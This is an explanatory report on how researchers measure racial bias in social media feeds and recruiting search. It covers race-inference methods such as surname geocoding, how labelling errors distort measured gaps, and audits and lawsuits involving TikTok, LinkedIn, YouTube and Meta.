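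Image software can classify race faster than human coders, but its racial biases were one reason Rohrbach and colleagues left race out of their audit of politicians' images. With a skin-tone scale, a coder or program matches a face to a chart of shades. This avoids guessing at identity, but it measures skin tone rather than race. Black people vary widely in skin tone, Hispanic people can be of any race, and lighting, make-up and video filters all change the shade on screen.

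Whatever method auditors use to label creators by race, they should test it on creators who have stated their race, because a good result for another attribute may not carry over. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, an audit of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, Behzad, Devic and colleagues inferred gender mainly from first names. These labels agreed with hand checks of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time, but a first name is a much weaker guide to race.

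Surnames and addresses are more useful, at least in the United States. A method known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines two census figures for each racial group: the share of people with a given surname who belong to the group, and the share of the group that lives in a given area. The probability that a person belongs to group r is

P(r | surname, area) = P(r | surname) × P(area | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

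Badrinarayanan and colleagues use invented people to illustrate the method, which estimates race from surname and postcode. Most Americans named Washington are Black, but the method gives a Washington with a Puerto Rican postcode a 91% chance of being Hispanic and an 8% chance of being Black. It suits LinkedIn, where members mostly use their real names, but is much less useful on TikTok, where many creators use nicknames and few publish an address.

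### How labelling errors change a gap

Imana and colleagues measured BISG's errors on 100,000 voters in North Carolina, one of the few states whose voter records include race. They labelled a voter as a given race when the estimated probability for that race passed 50%. Of the people labelled Black, about 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled White, about 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups. A higher threshold reduces these errors but leaves more people without a label.

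Labelling errors like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose posts by White creators reach 100 people on average, posts by Black creators reach 60, and an auditor's labels are as unreliable as those in North Carolina. Half of the creators labelled Black are not Black. If those creators reach as many people as White creators, the average for the group labelled Black is about 80. The average for creators labelled White is about 94, because some of them are Black. The auditor would therefore measure a gap of about 14 when the real gap is 40.

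Imana and colleagues prove a similar result for adverts. Errors in inferring race make an advertising system's bias towards one group look smaller than it is, but they don't create a false gap when the system favours neither.

The result depends on the errors being unrelated to reach. Suppose instead that half of the Black creators have darker skin and reach 40 people, while the other half have lighter skin and reach 80. The Black average is still 60. If coders recognise only the darker-skinned creators as Black, that average drops to 40. The lighter-skinned creators are counted as White, which lowers the White average only to 98 if one creator in five is Black. The measured gap is then 58 instead of 40. Imana and colleagues also cite a study of Uber users in which race inference overestimated some disparities and underestimated others, though it could still help identify the direction of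 a disparity.

LinkedIn counts each member towards every group's average in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, instead of assigning a label. This dilutes gaps too. If one Black creator reaches 60 people and one White creator reaches 100, the actual gap is 40, but the measured gap is 32 if the method is 90% sure of each creator's race and 8 if it is only 60% sure. Osoba and colleagues accept that measured disparities shrink towards zero when many members have vague estimates. A finding of no gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when the auditor has inferred race.

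### TikTok's suggested accounts

The best-known test of race in TikTok's recommendations is a 2020 experiment by Marc Faddoul, who studied AI and disinformation at the University of California, Berkeley. He opened a new account and found that whenever he followed someone, the app suggested accounts of people who closely resembled that person. According to Vox's *There's something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020), following Black men led to suggestions of more Black men, and following White men with beards led to more White men with beards. Faddoul told BuzzFeed News that this was a casual experiment and not research.

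Journalists partly reproduced Faddoul's result. When BuzzFeed News followed a Black woman from a new account, it got suggestions of other Black women, and when it followed a woman in a hijab, it got other women in hijabs. Vox got similar results when it repeated some of Faddoul's searches. But when Vox followed other accounts chosen at random, many of the suggested people did not look like the person followed and instead shared an interest with them, such as Broadway musicals or pets.

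TikTok said it had been unable to replicate the results. It attributed its suggestions to collaborative filtering, which suggests account B to people who follow account A because other followers of A also tend to follow B. Faddoul accepted that this could explain the pattern, but told Vox he thought it more likely that TikTok was analysing profile pictures. One of BuzzFeed News's examples fits TikTok's explanation better. Following Addison Rae, a popular creator, brought up other members of the Hype House, the group she belonged to, rather than strangers who looked like her. A researcher could test the two explanations by changing an account's profile picture while its followers stay the same. If the app then suggested different people alongside that account, this would show that the picture affects the suggestions.

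Under either explanation, the experiment shows that suggestions can be racially similar, since someone who followed a Black creator was shown other Black creators. It does not show that Black creators are suggested less often. Whether they gain or lose overall depends on whom people follow initially, as the simulations of homophily suggest. Faddoul was concerned that if the most popular creators are White, most new users will start by following a White creator and then be shown more White creators. Testing this would require counting suggested accounts by race, starting from a sample of the accounts that new users follow.

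### Reports from Black creators and users

Many Black creators believe that TikTok restricts their reach. The Star's *TikTok's Black creators say unfair-treatment complaints ignored* describes a 15-year-old with 675,000 followers who said her account had been blocked from posting seven times in eight weeks. Another creator, who makes videos about the history of oppression in America, said TikTok kept automatically removing them as hate speech or harassment. According to the article, influencers of every background complain about confusing enforcement, and data on whether Black creators lose more videos are hard to find.

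Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*, interviewed 12 Black TikTok creators in 2022, chosen to vary in follower count and kind of content. Two years earlier, TikTok had apologised to Black creators who felt "unsafe, unsupported, or suppressed". The creators interviewed described suppressed videos, harassment and trouble earning money, and they believed that the For You page, TikTok's main feed, filters out content from marginalised people. Harris and colleagues say they concentrated on perceptions because they could examine the algorithm only to a limited extent. Twelve interviews can show what creators experience and suspect, but not whether White creators with similar videos reach more people.

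Some of the reported problems could reduce creators' reach even if the ranking ignored race. Harris and colleagues cite research in which moderation software was more likely to classify Black users' speech as offensive. They also mention the creator Ziggi Tyler, who showed that TikTok flagged "Black Lives Matter" and "Black Support" in his profile text as inappropriate but did not flag "white supremacy". The Markup found a similar pattern in Google's tool for placing adverts on YouTube. An audit of feeds should therefore count the videos a platform removes or restricts as well as those it ranks low.

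Parfaite (2024), in *'Filtered Out' but Not Forgotten*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, studied Black users' views of the For You page. An analysis of how they discuss the algorithm found that some try to steer it, some run tests on it, and some watch it warily for signs of harm. In a survey, respondents whose race was more central to their sense of themselves tended to see the algorithm as both responsive and insensitive. From these two findings, Parfaite developed the idea of "algorithmic dissonance", the conflicting feelings of users who enjoy a feed they also think is biased. The survey can link identity to opinions about the feed, but it did not measure what the feed showed. Parfaite, a Black woman and former TikTok creator, says she doesn't intend to portray the algorithm as inherently racist.

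*Shade visibility* (2025), an article in *New Media & Society*, examines the role of colorism, or discrimination by skin tone, in how people perceive Black beauty influencers. It notes that Black women with darker skin face an additional barrier because Western beauty standards often treat them as the opposite of the ideal. The article studies perception and does not measure reach, but it raises a problem for audits that do. If a feed favours lighter-skinned Black creators, an audit with a single "Black" category could find fair treatment while darker-skinned creators remain hard to find. Recording skin tone as well as race would reveal the difference.

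In November 2025, some women on LinkedIn ran their own tests by changing their profiles to look like men's and comparing their reach. Fortune (2025) reports that one woman's impressions rose by 818% in a day compared with the previous seven days. But *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, in The Washington Post, reports that the reach of Cass Cooper, a Black writer, fell sharply when she posed as a White man and fell further when she posed as a Black man.

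These tests are weak evidence. Posts vary greatly in reach from day to day, and each woman compared different posts at different times. Cooper's result is also hard to explain as simple favouritism, since her reach fell when she posed as a White man. LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, replied that its algorithms do not use race or gender as a signal for visibility. A system that does not use race directly can still produce racial gaps through signals associated with race, such as whom a person is connected to.

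### What a controlled audit by race would need

A lawsuit against YouTube shows how hard it is to prove unequal treatment with examples. A group of Black and Hispanic creators alleged that YouTube restricted their videos but not similar ones by White users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint*. Tubefilter's *Judge rules in YouTube's favor, dismissing racial discrimination suit* (2023) reports that the judge did not dispute that the algorithm could be biased, but found too few examples, some of which weakened the creators' case. One was a satirical make-up tutorial on looking like Donald Trump, and its references to the Ku Klux Klan could have triggered the restriction regardless of who posted it. The court also thought a comparison of 32 videos with 58 others was too small to be reliable,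 according to Goldman's *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*.

Researchers have solved the matching problem for adverts with a method described by Imana and colleagues. An auditor runs two adverts, such as one for hip-hop and one for music in general, at the same time and for the same target audience. Other influences on who sees adverts, such as which users are online, affect both equally, so a difference in the racial make-up of the people who see them points to the platform's algorithm. With this method, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Meta showed job and housing adverts to racially skewed audiences even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally. The finding contributed to a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice and a 2022 settlement, under which Meta adjusts the delivery of such adverts.

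This is the strongest evidence of a racial skew in what feeds show, but it concerns how paid adverts are delivered to viewers of different races. It doesn't establish whether ordinary posts by Black creators reach fewer people, and no controlled audit of TikTok, Instagram or YouTube feeds appears to have done so. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reported that Instagram and YouTube Shorts had not been audited at all, and that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and their findings soon went out of date.

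A study of party politics on TikTok shows how much work it takes to audit a feed. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 usable experiments with automated accounts over 27 weeks and recorded more than 280,000 recommendations. They used 21 phones with faked locations in three states and reset them every week, as they describe in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. They matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes. Each account watched up to 400 videos from one party's channels and then scrolled through its feed for six days. The researchers attempted 567 experiments in total, but lost many to dropped connections and TikTok's bot detection.

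A version of the audit that tests for race could use the same equipment, but accounts that watch Black creators and accounts that watch White creators would have to watch the same kinds of video. Otherwise, a difference between their feeds might only reflect different interests, such as cooking and football. The auditor would also need accounts that start with no viewing history, to see what TikTok shows a newcomer.

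Labelling race would also take more work. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify the videos from their transcripts, which seldom reveal a speaker's race. Someone would have to look at the creators, and many videos show no face or more than one. Labelling creators instead of videos would reduce the work, because popular creators appear repeatedly. To use the available content as a benchmark, the auditor would also need to know how many suitable videos creators of each race had posted.

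The most disputed choice would be how to treat engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues found a partisan skew substantially larger than likes, comments, shares and follower counts would predict. In an audit of race, adjusting for these measures could hide part of the problem, because viewers' prejudices can affect likes just as they affect the clicks used to compute relevance scores. It would be better to report the gap with and without the adjustment. The auditor should also cluster the standard errors by account, since each account in the partisan audit supplied roughly 870 recommendations.

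Cloning accounts could make audits of race in feeds more precise. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cloned automated TikTok accounts so that several copies shared the same history. An audit of race could have one copy follow a Black creator and another follow a White creator with similar videos, then compare what each copy sees next.

*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares the positions of posts with identical text in the same Bluesky feed, using 64,853 sets of matching posts. Authors who were new to a feed scored 0.061 lower on reciprocal rank (1 divided by the position). For scale, third and fourth place differ by 0.083. The study is not about race, but an auditor could use the same method to compare identical posts by authors of different races. The auditor would have to report results with and without adjusting for authors' history in the feed, because past exclusion may be why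 a group has more newcomers.

Tracking public view counts takes fewer resources but provides weaker evidence. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) followed 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts, recording their plays, likes and comments every hour. It measured reach as plays relative to followers, and warned that this mixes TikTok's distribution with the audience's reactions. Only TikTok's own records could separate the two. The same measure for Black and White creators could show a gap in reach, but not whether the algorithm caused it.

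### Measurements with the platforms' own data

LinkedIn has published the most detailed results by race. Osoba and colleagues describe a setup in which one team holds encrypted race estimates and another holds ranking data, so neither sees both for any member. They used it to test two ranking systems. For the first, which ranks members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members as a single group with everyone else. They looked at adjacent members from different groups and treated the order as unjustified if the lower-ranked member turned out to be more relevant. They found no significant sign of this in the top six places. For the second, which recommends items (apparently jobs) to members, they found no significant difference in quality across six racial and ethnic groups.

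These results are only partly reassuring. Osoba and colleagues do not identify either system as LinkedIn's feed. Using estimated race makes real gaps look smaller, and the test for members is only as fair as LinkedIn's measure of relevance. Their rule for detecting bias is also lenient, because it requires that the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For example, if two groups score 0.50 and 0.56, each with a margin of error of 0.04, the intervals overlap. But the difference of 0.06 is slightly larger than its own margin of about 0.057, so it would be significant in an ordinary test.

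Behzad and colleagues audited a related LinkedIn product, the tool recruiters use to search for candidates. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and found minority groups under-represented near the top of many lists. The published article gives detailed results only for gender and leaves those for race to an extended version. They worked without LinkedIn's permission, through a limited subscription that showed at most 2,000 candidates a day. The subscription also hid people too far from the account holder's network, so they did not see the lists a large employer would see.

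Platforms can give outsiders better access than this. For *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), LinkedIn let four remote auditors run queries on 70 million feed-ranking events without seeing individual records. The auditors compared the industries in the feed with American employment figures, but did not examine the races of the people posting. The same arrangement could in principle work with LinkedIn's race estimates, which would allow an audit of the feed itself by race.

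In December 2020, YouTube announced that it would ask creators for their race, gender and sexual orientation to check how its search, recommendation and payment systems treat them, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Wants To Use Creators' Data To See If Its Algorithms Target* (2020) reported. The survey now runs in ten countries. YouTube promises on its help page to fix any problems and share its progress, but the page includes no results. Creators who distrust the platform may be the least likely to answer, so YouTube would also need to publish how many people responded and how they differ from other creators.

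The European Union's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society in the EU. This data could include the records that outside audits of TikTok lack, but not creators' race. Osoba and colleagues point out that EU countries have no common set of ethnic categories like the American one, and that the groups that face discrimination differ by country. Even with full access to a platform's records, researchers would have to decide which groups to compare and find out who belongs to them.
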